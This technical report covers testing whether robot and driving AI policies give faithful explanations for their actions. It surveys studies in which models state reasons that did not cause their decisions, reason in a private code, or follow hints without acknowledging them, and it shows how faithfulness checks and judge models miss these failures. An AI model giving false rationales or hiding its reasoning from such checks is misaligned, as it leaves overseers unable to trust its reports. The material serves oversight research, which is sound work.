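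In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers had used saliency maps to explain software that plays Atari games. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the software's behaviour, but only three came with further experiments.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of this kind by changing the game. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and saliency maps often highlight a gap, or tunnel, in the wall. A popular explanation is that the software has learned to aim at tunnels. If that were right, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel when they moved the wall and its tunnel sideways. Instead, it faded when the tunnel moved left and grew stronger when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

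In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes altered the rewards the software earned, usually because its character died early, but the highlighting hardly changed. The maps correctly showed that the score affected play, but not how it did so.

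Close enemies seemed to be highlighted more, so the third explanation was that the software monitors for nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames, the researchers found no substantial relationship between an enemy's distance and its highlighting, and moving the enemies made almost no difference.

In the tunnel and enemy tests, the researchers measured changes in the highlighting, not in how the software played. The results therefore undermine what was inferred from the saliency map, but the software might still avoid enemies. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring the software's behavior but not for explaining it. The delivery robot's engineer could use a saliency map to choose which object to erase first.

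Attention weights show where information may flow inside a network, but not what the network does with it, which is why the attention shares in Song and colleagues' driving model settled so little. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, treat such shares as description only, and measure the contribution of the picture by replacing it with a black frame:

contribution = log p(d | picture) − log p(d | black frame)

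Here p(d | picture) is the probability the model gives to decision d. If blacking out the picture lowers the probability of "stop" from 0.9 to 0.3, the contribution is log 3, or about 1.1. The researchers use the correct decision as d. An engineer investigating a mistake should instead use the decision the robot made.

### From pixels to concepts

A highlighted pedestrian could matter to the network as a person, a dark shape or an obstacle of a certain height. Concept methods address this by testing whether an idea that people can name is represented in the network and influences its output. The usual tool is a concept activation vector, which an engineer could build for "pedestrian" as follows:

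- She collects pictures with a pedestrian at the kerb and similar pictures without one.
- She runs them all through the network and saves the activations at one layer. Each picture becomes a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has numbers.
- She trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups with a flat boundary. The direction that points straight across the boundary, towards the pedestrian pictures, is the concept vector v.
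- For each test scene, she calculates whether a tiny step along v would strengthen the braking command.

The last step uses the gradient of the braking command f with respect to the activations h:

sensitivity = ∇f(h) · v

The concept's score is the share of test scenes in which this sensitivity is positive. A score of 0.9 means that a small push towards "pedestrian" would increase braking in nine out of ten scenes. The score doesn't measure the size of the increase, so a consistent but negligible influence can score 1.

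If most of the pedestrian pictures also show a red light, v will point partly towards "red light". The engineer therefore needs equal numbers of pictures of all four combinations of pedestrian and light.

### Attaching uncertainty to a concept

Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* that concept explanations are noisy. One reason is that many different boundaries may separate the same two groups of pictures, and each gives a different vector. In *BaTCAVe*, Sagar, Taparia and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to robots and added a measure of this uncertainty. Their software estimates how probable each possible vector is, samples many of them and calculates a score for each. It then reports the mean and standard deviation of the scores.

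If the classifier cannot separate the two groups, the user should ignore the score. If it separates them well but the scores vary widely, there are several possible explanations. Scores are most trustworthy when the classifier is accurate and the scores vary little.

In one experiment, a small wheeled robot called a JetBot learned to avoid an orange box. Sagar and colleagues showed the training pictures to 20 engineering students, and many guessed that the network would learn to recognise orange. According to BaTCAVe, the network had mainly learned to distinguish dark objects from light ones. The researchers then gradually changed the brightness of the box and confirmed that this affected the network's output, which is stronger evidence than the BaTCAVe score that prompted the test. Retraining only the network's last layer made orange more important than darkness, so the method also helped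 them find a remedy.

They also tested a simulated robot arm that received exact positions instead of camera images. The table gives the mean score and standard deviation for how strongly each of four inputs explained some of the arm's movements.

| Task and direction | Object data | Gripper position | Gripper orientation | Gripper opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, upwards | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.99 ± 0.04 | 0.42 ± 0.49 | 0.39 ± 0.48 |
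| Pick and place, along x | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.54 ± 0.49 | 0.96 ± 0.16 | 0.09 ± 0.09 |
| Fit a nut, along x | 0.64 ± 0.47 | 0.59 ± 0.49 | 0.44 ± 0.49 | 0.87 ± 0.32 |

The large standard deviations mean that equally reasonable vectors gave opposite answers. A score that lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.42 cannot have a standard deviation above √(0.42 × 0.58), or 0.49, so a result of 0.42 ± 0.49 means that almost every vector scored close to 0 or close to 1. All four results in the nut task are near the limit for their averages. Only the first two rows support the researchers' statement that object data scored high with low uncertainty.

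The results were also highly uncertain when an arm had to lift the cube using camera images. A camera-based delivery robot is more like that arm than like the one given exact positions.

In a driving simulator, the concept "black shades", which stood for the road, scored 0 in the last image-processing layer and 0.822 in a later layer. The score of 0 shows only that pushing that layer towards "black" never increased the steering command. The image-processing layers could still have misrepresented the road, so the scores don't justify Sagar and colleagues' conclusion that the car's errors originated elsewhere.

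The method can test only concepts that someone thinks of. If nobody proposes "darkness", the engineer will find that orange has some influence and may stop there.

### Information that the network holds but does not use

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a particular fact from a network's activations. The classifier that produces a concept vector is one example. If a probe can detect from the delivery robot's activations whether a pedestrian is present, the network holds that information. The braking may still depend on something else, just as a driver can notice a pedestrian but stop because the light is red.

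Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found that probes could easily read the instruction from the activations of VLAs that control robot arms, but that the instruction often made little difference when the scene already revealed the task. On a set of such tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time with the instruction and 96.0 per cent with an empty one. On LIBERO-Goal, where every task takes place in the same scene, removing the instruction cut success from 98.8 to 12.0 per cent.

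An accurate summary of the activations can also leave out information the robot needs. Grant and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild activations from a small number of active features, which people can then try to interpret. One version, for a VLA called π0.5, averaged the activations over the 50 positions from which the model produces its actions. It reproduced more than 95 per cent of the variance in its input, but when the researchers fed its output back into the policy, the success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent. The averaging had removed the distinction between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

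### Replacing and steering activations

To find out whether the network uses a piece of information, the engineer has to change that information inside the network. She keeps the picture and text the same, overwrites some activations while the network runs, and checks whether the action changes. This is the internal counterpart of erasing an object from the scene.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, intervened on neurons inside the policy network. In certain layers, each active neuron adds a fixed vector to the network's calculation. The researchers checked which words each vector made more likely and grouped the neurons under themes such as "slow", "fast" and "up". They then held a group's activation at a chosen strength while the policy ran. In simulation, strengthening "fast" neurons in OpenVLA moved the gripper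 27.73 per cent further on average than strengthening "slow" ones.

On a real arm, the researchers ran another model, π0-FAST, ten times per condition. Steering the "low" neurons made the arm carry a toy penguin lower, while steering randomly chosen neurons had little effect. Adding the word "low" to the instruction worked less well than steering. Steering the "high" neurons left the height roughly unchanged. In the speed test, steering the "slow" neurons changed the model's output, but steering the "fast" neurons made little difference. The arm always carried out the unsteered action in that test, so the result concerns the movements the model proposed.

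Steering shows that a group of neurons can slow a robot, but those neurons may have been inactive on the day it slowed. The meaning of a group can also be uncertain. Häon and colleagues warn that neurons labelled "slow" might represent both careful movement and being stuck.

Grant and colleagues replaced much more at once. They recorded a policy's activations during one task, then inserted them while the policy faced a different scene and instruction. π0.5 followed the recorded task's movements 99.6 per cent of the time across 1,968 episodes. The figures for two other models, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, were 52.1 and 57.0 per cent. These are harder to interpret because the measure is based on which of two tasks the resulting action resembles more, so actions scrambled by the insertion would resemble the recorded task about half the time.

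Tests on a physical arm showed that the inserted activations encoded a location rather than the idea of a particular block. The researchers moved the target block 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and either closed on empty air or picked up whatever block was there. Similarly, an engineer who transplants activations from a scene with a pedestrian might be transplanting "obstacle one metre ahead on the left" rather than the concept of a pedestrian.

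Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, used a finer version called activation patching. They ran each model with a correct instruction and again with an altered one. In a third run, they kept the altered instruction but restored one layer's activations from the correct run:

effect of a layer = error after restoring it − error with the altered instruction

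A large change shows that the layer carries information that affects the action. Both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 reacted strongly when the researchers reversed a direction such as "left" or deleted the instruction, but comparatively little when the instruction named an object that was not in the scene. If such a robot says it acted "because you asked for the cup", an engineer has reason to doubt it.

Restoring every layer separately takes many runs, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. These estimates closely matched the real effects in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5. Concept scores also depend on gradients, so they too need to be checked against real effects. The size of a change in activations is also an unreliable guide to its effect on the action. In GR00T N1.7, reversed directions had some of the largest estimated effects on the action but changed the overall pattern of activations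 comparatively little.

### Did the "pedestrian" representation drive the braking?

The delivery robot's engineer builds a unit-length concept vector v for "pedestrian" from pictures that balance red and green lights. In half of the pictures without a pedestrian, she places a litter bin at the same spot on the kerb, so that v does not simply represent "obstacle here".

She then measures how far the activations h extend along v, which is h · v. Suppose this value averages 0.2 in scenes without a pedestrian and was 3.0 when the robot began to brake. She replays that moment and lowers the value to 0.2, leaving everything else in the layer unchanged:

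h′ = h − (h · v − 0.2) v

In the original run, the robot planned to travel 1.2 metres in the next three seconds. If it now plans to travel 4.5 metres, the representation was necessary for the stop. If it still plans to travel 1.2 metres, something else may have caused the stop, or the network may hold the same information in other layers. She should repeat the test across several layers before concluding that the pedestrian didn't matter.

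As with edits to the text and the scene, she needs controls. Changing the activations by the same amount in a random direction should not change the path, and neither should removing "parked van". These edits could also damage the network. X-VLA, one of the models Grant and colleagues tested, failed every task when they set any single layer to zero.

Finally, she raises the value to 3.0 in a scene where the crossing is empty, the light is green and the robot normally drives on. If the robot stops, the representation is also enough to cause braking in that scene. To test the words "about to cross", she can build a second vector from pedestrians walking towards the road and pedestrians walking along it.

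If removing the pedestrian representation releases the brakes and the control interventions have no effect, the claim that the pedestrian contributed to the stop is well supported, even if editing the text had no effect. To call the rationale complete, she would have to repeat the test for the red light.

### Policies that reason in vectors

Some newer policies don't put their reasoning into words at all. They calculate a few vectors, often called latent reasoning, and use them to choose the action. One motive is speed. A network writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the time before the path is ready as

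time = n × C + G

where n is the number of tokens, C the time for each and G the time to generate the path. If the delivery robot wrote 40 tokens at 25 milliseconds each, it would travel 1.5 metres before it had finished its sentence. Two vectors at the same rate would take 0.05 seconds, or 7.5 centimetres.

Wu, Matsushima and Ota built a policy that uses at most two such vectors and never turns them into text (*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, 2026). They argue that a sentence covers too many movements to guide the next one precisely. On a benchmark with objects moved from their usual places, their policy succeeded 39.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.8 per cent for π0.5.

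They also trained the vectors so that a second copy of the model could act on them, which they call self-verification. This tests whether the vectors are useful, which makes them functional reasoning in this report's terms. The second copy is a running average of the first, so it isn't an independent check. The training also doesn't require either copy to describe the vectors correctly.

People can inspect these vectors only through plots that compress them to a few dimensions. In one trial, someone threw a pair of socks from the robot's left to its right as the robot reached for them. The plotted vectors moved from the pattern for socks on the left towards the pattern for socks on the right. Wu and colleagues interpret this as the policy adjusting its reasoning, but the plot alone cannot show whether the vectors represented the socks, the arm's next movement or both.

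Other designs keep some words. *Think Densely, Act Sparsely* (2026) describes a driving model that adds compact vectors to the images from each camera and still generates text. In ColaVLA, according to *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), the vectors stand for manoeuvres such as "yield". Lin and colleagues keep a full explanation but have the model choose the action first. Choosing the action first improved performance in both driving and manipulation, but it makes every explanation a post-hoc rationale. When the explanation came first, replacing it with a wrong one cut a navigation score from 72.14 to 11.84 per cent, so the explanation had strongly influenced the decision.

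Developers could also train a decoder to translate the vectors into sentences. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, calls for probing, decoding, consistency checks or intervention tests to establish whether latent reasoning is faithful. Decoding alone cannot establish faithfulness, because a decoder can produce a plausible but false reason, just as a language model can when explaining a log.

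Suppose a decoder turns the delivery robot's vectors into "A pedestrian is about to cross". Editing that sentence wouldn't affect the robot's decision, because the policy doesn't take it as input. The engineer can first repeat the blank-camera test, this time checking whether the decoded sentence still mentions a pedestrian.

She can then restore the pictures and alter the vectors just enough for the decoded sentence to become "The crossing is clear". If the robot drives on, and equally large changes that don't alter the sentence don't change its path, this is meaningful evidence that the decoded reason was a real cause of the decision to stop. If the robot still stops, the decoder may be reading a part of the vectors that the policy ignores.

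## How often the check itself is wrong

An engineer can test a stated reason by editing the delivery robot's text, scene or activations, but she usually can't check whether the result is right. To measure how often the test is wrong, she has to run it on policies where she built in the causes of the decisions.

The right answer is the cause the policy actually uses, even if that cause is spurious. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) applies this rule to explanation methods in general.

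### Policies with a built-in cause

The engineer could train a copy of the robot's network on edited recordings in which the robot stops whenever, and only when, a yellow sticker is visible on the signal pole. Pedestrians appear equally often with and without the sticker, so they don't help predict a stop. The training text names a pedestrian as the reason for stopping whenever one is visible. If the trained robot stops at a crossing with both a sticker and a pedestrian, its explanation that it stopped for the pedestrian is false.

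She then trains another copy whose text names the sticker, so its rationales for the same stops are true. Before testing, she must show each copy all four combinations of sticker and pedestrian to confirm that it learned the shortcut. She then runs the test on both copies to measure how many unfaithful rationales it catches and how many faithful ones it wrongly flags.

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) notes that driving planners already use the ego state as a shortcut, so it would be a more realistic shortcut to plant than a sticker.

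Two further controls vary the input to the action head, the part of the network that outputs the action. In the first, the action head receives only the text. Text alone can't specify where the kerb is, so this head's output is limited to "stop" or "go". In the second, the action head never receives the text. Some driving models already work this way, including OmniDrive, which Manalu and colleagues left out of their tests for that reason.

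| Control policy | Editing the text | Editing the scene | Sound verdict on "because a pedestrian was about to cross" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted sticker | Doesn't settle the matter | Erasing the pedestrian changes nothing, and erasing the sticker makes the robot go | Unfaithful |
| Head receives only the text | A contrary decision makes the robot go, and a paraphrase changes nothing | Nothing changes while the text stays fixed | The text caused the stop, but a scene test must show what caused the text |
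| Head never receives the text | Nothing changes, down to the last decimal place | Erasing the pedestrian may change the path | The text didn't cause the stop, but the pedestrian may have |

If editing the text changes the path of a policy that can't receive text, the engineer's test has a fault, such as a random seed that changes between runs. A consistency check will pass many of the sticker policy's false rationales.

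She can also add a decoy that should have no effect on the decision. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) describes adding a bright pixel to one corner of the test images that was absent during training. The network never learned to use the pixel, so an explanation based on it is probably wrong. For the delivery robot, the engineer could paste the yellow sticker into the ordinary policy's input pictures, confirm that this doesn't change the robot's path, and count how often her test identifies the sticker as a cause.

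### What known causes have revealed

Most published benchmarks with planted causes use language models or simple classifiers rather than robots. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) changed what copies of a language model treated as fact, so that one copy treated Berlin as the capital of France and another treated London as the capital. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, but for different reasons. The explanation "Because Berlin is the capital" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

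A good faithfulness measure should score a faithful explanation higher than an unfaithful one. Zaman and Srivastava calculated how often seven measures did so, on four tasks and two models. The table gives the results on two of the tasks for the four text edits that Lanham and colleagues introduced. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Edit to the reasoning | Fact checking, Qwen | Fact checking, Gemma | Counting objects, Qwen | Counting objects, Gemma |
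|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Replace it with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
| Insert a mistake | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
| Reword it | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |

Replacing the reasoning with dots picked out the faithful explanation 82 per cent of the time for one model and 28 per cent for the other. No measure was significantly better than guessing in all its results. Rewording was the most dependable, but it was significantly better than guessing in only five of its eight results and never scored above 0.61.

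Some of the lowest scores are due to ties. Measures that give only a yes-or-no verdict often gave both explanations the same verdict, and the calculation counts a tie as a failure, so these measures scored close to zero. When the researchers used the change in the answer's probability instead, the score for cutting the reasoning short rose from 0.030 to 0.752 for Qwen on the fact-checking task. The planting also sometimes failed. On a task about analogies, the edited models assigned the higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation less than half the time, so a low score there may be due to a bad control rather than a bad measure.

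Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, planted faults in the reasoning itself. They trained copies of a seven-billion-parameter language model to solve puzzles with the answer already in the question, with reasoning in a private code, or with reasoning about an unrelated puzzle. Then they removed, reworded or replaced the reasoning and measured the probability of the original answer. They predicted these results:

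| Reasoning | Removed | Reworded | Replaced with unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Answer less likely | Little change | Answer less likely |
| In code | Answer less likely | Answer less likely | Answer less likely |
| About an unrelated puzzle | Answer less likely | Little change | Little change |
| Written with the answer already given | Little change | No prediction | No prediction |

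Each edit detected the fault it was meant to detect, although the signal from rewording faded as training went on. The copy that knew the answer in advance was an easy case, because the question still contained the answer after the researchers removed the reasoning. Their score for removal also exaggerates small effects when the model is nearly certain:

score = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

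Here p is the probability of the answer with the reasoning and q the probability without it. A fall from 0.9 to 0.1 scores 0.91, but a fall from 0.99 to 0.90 still scores 0.83. An engineer who adapts this test should report the two probabilities as well as the score.

Planted causes can also vary in strength. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to give particular weights to the features of a choice. The models' reported weights correlated with the real ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, so the reports accounted for between a quarter and a third of the variation in the real weights. A test that sorts rationales into faithful and unfaithful would have to set a cutoff for such results.

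Tests inside the network need controls just as much. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) used a test that turned a feature on and measured how far the output rose. In a small model with a known answer, turning the feature on instead pushed the output below zero. The model cut off negative values, so the test showed no effect. The delivery robot's engineer could make the same error by pushing the activations away from "pedestrian" at an empty crossing, where the robot isn't braking anyway.

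Internal tests can also err in the other direction. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that searches a network for a place where a proposed cause seems to control the output. Suppose one direction in the robot's activations registers pedestrians and an unrelated one makes it brake. The search can combine the two and wrongly report that the network brakes for pedestrians. The paper found such false causes in models doing grammar and addition. The sticker policy would reveal this error, because its engineer knows that pedestrians don't make it stop.

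### Measures that disagree

When two faithfulness measures give different results for the same model, at least one may be wrong, or they may be measuring different things. Manalu and colleagues' results are a clear example. They contradicted the driving decision in each model's text by having a language model rewrite it, by negating it with a template, or by inserting a decision from another scene. The table shows how much each edit changed the path, minus the effect of a paraphrase, as a share of the change from blanking the cameras. The last column shows how often the model's path, without any edit, ended on the side its text named.

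| Model | Rewritten | Negated | From another scene | Path went to the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% | 1% | 4% | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 3% | 2% | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 19% | 18% | 14% | 71 of 155 (46%) |

AutoVLA ranks best of these models on agreement between text and path, while Alpamayo 1.5 ranks best on the effect of contrary text. AutoVLA's text and path may agree because both follow the images. Alpamayo's low agreement may partly come from how agreement is measured, since a car that nudges left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up further right. The result for Alpamayo-R1 also depends on the choice of contrary text, and a researcher who used only the template would have found almost no effect.

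Different measures can also give different results on the same text. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) gave 12 language models questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and kept the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to that answer. The hint had evidently influenced each of these answers, so the measures only had to determine whether the reasoning acknowledged it. A search for set phrases found an acknowledgement in 74.4 per cent of cases. The same search backed by a panel of language models found one in 82.6 per cent, and a single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, found one in 69.7 per cent.

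The gap was widest where the hint was somebody's opinion. The search with the panel passed 97.3 per cent of those texts and Claude passed 53.9 per cent, with a kappa of only 0.06. The panel method alone passed 883 texts, and Claude alone passed two. Young attributes the gap to the panel method accepting any mention of the hint, while Claude passed a text only if its reasoning depended on the hint. The choice of method also changed the models' ranking, with Qwen3.5-27B falling from first place to seventh.

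Other comparisons on language models point the same way:

- In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two measures disagreed on 48 per cent of explanations in one set of questions, averaged over four models. Two tossed coins would disagree on 50 per cent.
- *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compared measures with labels for individual pieces of reasoning. On a set of logic questions, inserting mistakes reached kappas between 0.06 and 0.30, and cutting the reasoning short between −0.15 and 0.13. The labels rest on visible signs of unfaithfulness and not on known causes, so some of the errors may lie in the labels.
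- *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* found that a hint test failed at least 80 per cent of texts, but for some models other tests cleared more than half of those. When one model could write 16 versions of its reasoning, the chance that at least one mentioned a professor's hint rose to nearly 90 per cent.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that such measures capture different aspects of faithfulness and aren't interchangeable. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) separates tests that change the text or input from tests that change what the model has learned. The delivery robot's engineer should therefore choose a test that matches the claim. For a claim about the pedestrian, that means editing the scene rather than the text.

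### How many flags are right

Suppose controls show that a check catches 90 per cent of unfaithful rationales and wrongly flags 16 per cent of faithful ones. How far a supervisor can rely on a flag also depends on how common unfaithful rationales are. The table illustrates this with invented figures for 1,000 rationales.

| | 30% are unfaithful | 5% are unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful rationales flagged | 270 of 300 | 45 of 50 |
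| Faithful rationales flagged | 112 of 700 | 152 of 950 |
| Share of flags that are right | 71% | 23% |
| Unfaithful share of unflagged rationales | 4.9% | 0.6% |

In general, if u is the share of unfaithful rationales, s the share of those that the check catches and f the share of faithful ones it flags, then

share of flags that are right = su / [su + f(1 − u)]

More than three in four of the flags a supervisor receives from the better-behaved robot will be false alarms. She should treat a flag as a reason to look at the camera picture, not as proof that the robot gave a false reason. If she gets used to dismissing flags, she will also dismiss the 45 that are right.

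Running a second, different check on the flagged rationales can reduce false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first check and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, about 62 per cent of the rationales flagged by both will be unfaithful. If both checks use the same judge model, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the improvement may disappear.

The share of flagged rationales is also a poor estimate of how many are unfaithful. In the 5 per cent case, the check flags 197 of 1,000, nearly four times the real number. An engineer who knows the error rates can correct for this:

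u = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

With these figures, the estimated share of unfaithful rationales is (0.197 − 0.16) / (0.90 − 0.16), or 5 per cent. But this estimate is sensitive to errors in f. If the check flags 10 per cent of faithful rationales instead of 16, the same 197 flags imply that 12 per cent are unfaithful. Error rates measured on a sticker policy may also differ from those on the robot in the street, whose shortcuts could be harder to detect.

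### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the engineer tests 300 rationales and confirms no failures, after a slower and more accurate test has cleared the false alarms. If the real failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials would be (1 − p)ⁿ. She finds the highest rate that would still give a clean record 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

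After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a robot that makes 2,000 stops a day would give a false reason about 20 times a day. The upper limit is roughly 3 / n, where n is the number of trials, so ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

This holds only if the trials are independent. At ten pictures a second, the robot produces 300 frames in half a minute at one crossing. They show the same pedestrian, light and weather, and if the rationale is faithful in one frame it will probably be faithful in the next. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

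effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

Here m is the number of frames from each drive and r is the correlation between results from the same drive. With ten drives of 30 frames and a correlation of 0.9, the 300 frames are equivalent to about 11 independent trials, and finding no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 24 per cent. The simplest remedy is to take one decision from each drive. Rerunning one scene with 300 random seeds doesn't help, because it shows only how the network behaves in that scene.

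Rare situations need a sample of their own. If 2 per cent of crossings happen at night in the rain, a random sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Even if the robot's rationales are right in all six, that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 39 per cent. A robot whose rationales failed every time on rainy nights could still be right 98 per cent of the time overall. The engineer therefore has to find or stage perhaps 300 rainy-night crossings and report them separately.

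### When a model is the judge

Developers often use a judge model to check rationales because people can't read thousands of them. The judge also makes errors, even when it agrees closely with human annotators, as Gemini did in the study by Foutter and colleagues. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, the judge agreed with the researchers' labels 80 per cent of the time.

A judge may make the same mistakes as the model it judges, especially if both learned from similar data. In CausalDriveBench, Claude Opus 4.6 often mistook visible objects for causes. If the delivery robot's network makes the same mistake, a judge like this will accept "because a pedestrian was about to cross" whenever a pedestrian is in view. Manalu and colleagues reduced a related risk by using one family of models to edit the text and another to classify it. Models from different companies can still share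 a weakness, so the engineer should also include rationales that she knows from the controls to be true or false.

Fluent text can get higher marks than it deserves, as Xie and colleagues saw with graders based on GPT models. Young also cites a study that identified 12 types of bias in judge models and found that significant biases persist in advanced ones. To measure the bias toward fluent text, the engineer can give the judge a polished and a clumsy version of each claim. If the verdict changes, the judge is responding to style.

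A judge can't tell from one still image whether a person at the kerb is stepping forward or standing still, and even two images taken a tenth of a second apart may not be enough. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 14 centimetres in that time, which at a distance of 20 metres might be seven pixels in the original image, and fewer if the judge receives a smaller copy. The engineer can test the judge by playing the frames in reverse, so that a pedestrian who was approaching the road backs away from it. If the judge still accepts "about to cross", it isn't using the motion. It would be safer to give the judge measured positions and speeds.

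### A form for reporting the result

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, propose that anyone who uses reasoning text to explain a model should report an assessment of its faithfulness alongside. Young asks for a range of results from several methods, along with the exact instructions given to any judge model. A single percentage labelled "faithfulness" meets neither request. The delivery robot's engineer could fit what a reader needs into a short form, filled in here with invented figures:

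| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | A pedestrian about to cross contributed to the robot's first decision to brake |
| Alternative causes tested | Red light, falling speed in the ego state, parked van, habit of slowing at this spot |
| Conditions | 300 drives, one decision from each, at 300 crossings with signals, in dry daylight; no tests at night or in rain |
| Method | Erased each factor from all cameras and earlier frames, with a wall patch as control; no judge model |
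| Error rates | On control policies, caught 90 of 100 unfaithful rationales and wrongly flagged 16 of 100 faithful ones |
| Result | Flagged 59 of 300, which implies that about 5% are unfaithful (95% range roughly 0 to 16%) |

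## What to do when a rationale fails

A check has flagged the delivery robot's explanation, "I stopped because a pedestrian was about to cross". The explanation may be false, the stop may be a mistake, or the check may have raised a false alarm. The right response depends on how much time is available. Within a second or two, software can change only what the robot displays and what it does next. Over weeks, engineers can retrain the policy or redesign it.

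### Responses while the robot is running

An unfaithful rationale doesn't make the action wrong. If a robot stopped because of a localization fault but its rationale gave a different reason, stopping was still right, and software that cancelled the stop because the rationale failed a check would send a lost robot into the road. A braking robot should therefore keep braking while software handles the failed rationale. If the robot plans to cross and its rationale fails a check, it should wait at the kerb.

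The simplest response is to withhold the failed rationale and show the operator the camera picture and the planned path. Without a convincing false reason to rely on, she has to look at the evidence. The software should still log the rationale and the reason for withholding it. In Magistrali and Shani's groups of agents, software that discarded contradictory reasons also removed the signs of a problem from the finished records.

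Labelling a flagged rationale "unverified" keeps it available. The label "false" would usually be wrong, because fewer than one flag in four was right when 5 per cent of the rationales were unfaithful. Labelling unflagged rationales "verified" would also be wrong, since a rationale can pass a consistency check without having influenced the action. If engineers have tested the rationales only in dry daylight, the software can label every rationale from a rainy night "unverified" without checking any of them. This suits an operator who has two seconds to decide on an override.

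Asking the operator takes longer and can use up much of her day. If a robot makes 2,000 stops a day and the check flags 19.7 per cent of its rationales, it would send her 394 requests. At half a minute each, she would spend more than three hours a day answering one robot. The software should ask only when the robot can wait safely and her answer could change what it does next.

If nobody can answer in time, the robot needs a safe fallback that doesn't depend on the suspect text. It can stay at the kerb if it hasn't started crossing. Halfway across the road, stopping would leave it in front of traffic, so it may be safer to continue to the far side. A fallback based on a wrong conclusion can also do harm, as the Cruise car's programmed response to a side collision did.

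### Checking each sentence against the picture

Software can also correct a rationale before the robot acts on it. *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that answer questions about pictures. Its method, FaithAct, checks each reasoning step before accepting it.

A language model lists the objects that the step mentions. One vision model estimates the probability that each object is in the picture, and another tries to locate it and reports its confidence. The software combines the two numbers:

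c = 0.7 × presence + 0.3 × location

An object scores 0 if c is below 0.4, 1 if c is above 0.6, and c otherwise. The step's score is the average over its objects. If the score is too low, the model rewrites the step using what the vision models detected. For example, a "pedestrian" with a presence of 0.30 and a location confidence of 0.20 gives a c of 0.27 and scores 0, so the delivery robot would have to rewrite its sentence.

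On four sets of questions, FaithAct raised a Qwen model's average score from 48.2 per cent with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 58.9 per cent, and an InternVL model's from 46.6 to 56.9 per cent. However, the same scoring method guided the rewriting and graded the result, so some of the gain may come from text that the scorer wrongly rates highly.

Li and colleagues measure perceptual faithfulness, which they distinguish from whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. If a robot says it stopped for a pedestrian who is visible at the kerb, its explanation passes a test of perceptual faithfulness even if a localization fault caused the stop. They hypothesize that models whose reasoning stays close to the picture will also tend to act consistently with it.

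The rewriting also has to happen before the network generates its action, or the corrected sentence will be a post-hoc rationale.

### Choosing an action that matches the text

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) change the action rather than the text. Their method, SEAL, is for a robot arm whose policy alternates between writing the next step of a plan and carrying it out. The plans were usually better than the movements. In one set of familiar tasks, every plan was correct, and most failures happened while carrying it out. For example, the arm grasped the cream cheese when the plan was to pick up the soup.

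SEAL intervenes after the policy has written a step such as "pick up the soup":

- The policy samples up to ten action sequences for that step.
- Parallel copies of the simulator carry out the sequences, each continuing until the policy is ready to write again.
- GPT-4o receives the text of the step with pictures from before and after each sequence, and judges whether the sequence achieved the step.
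- The robot executes the first sequence that passes.

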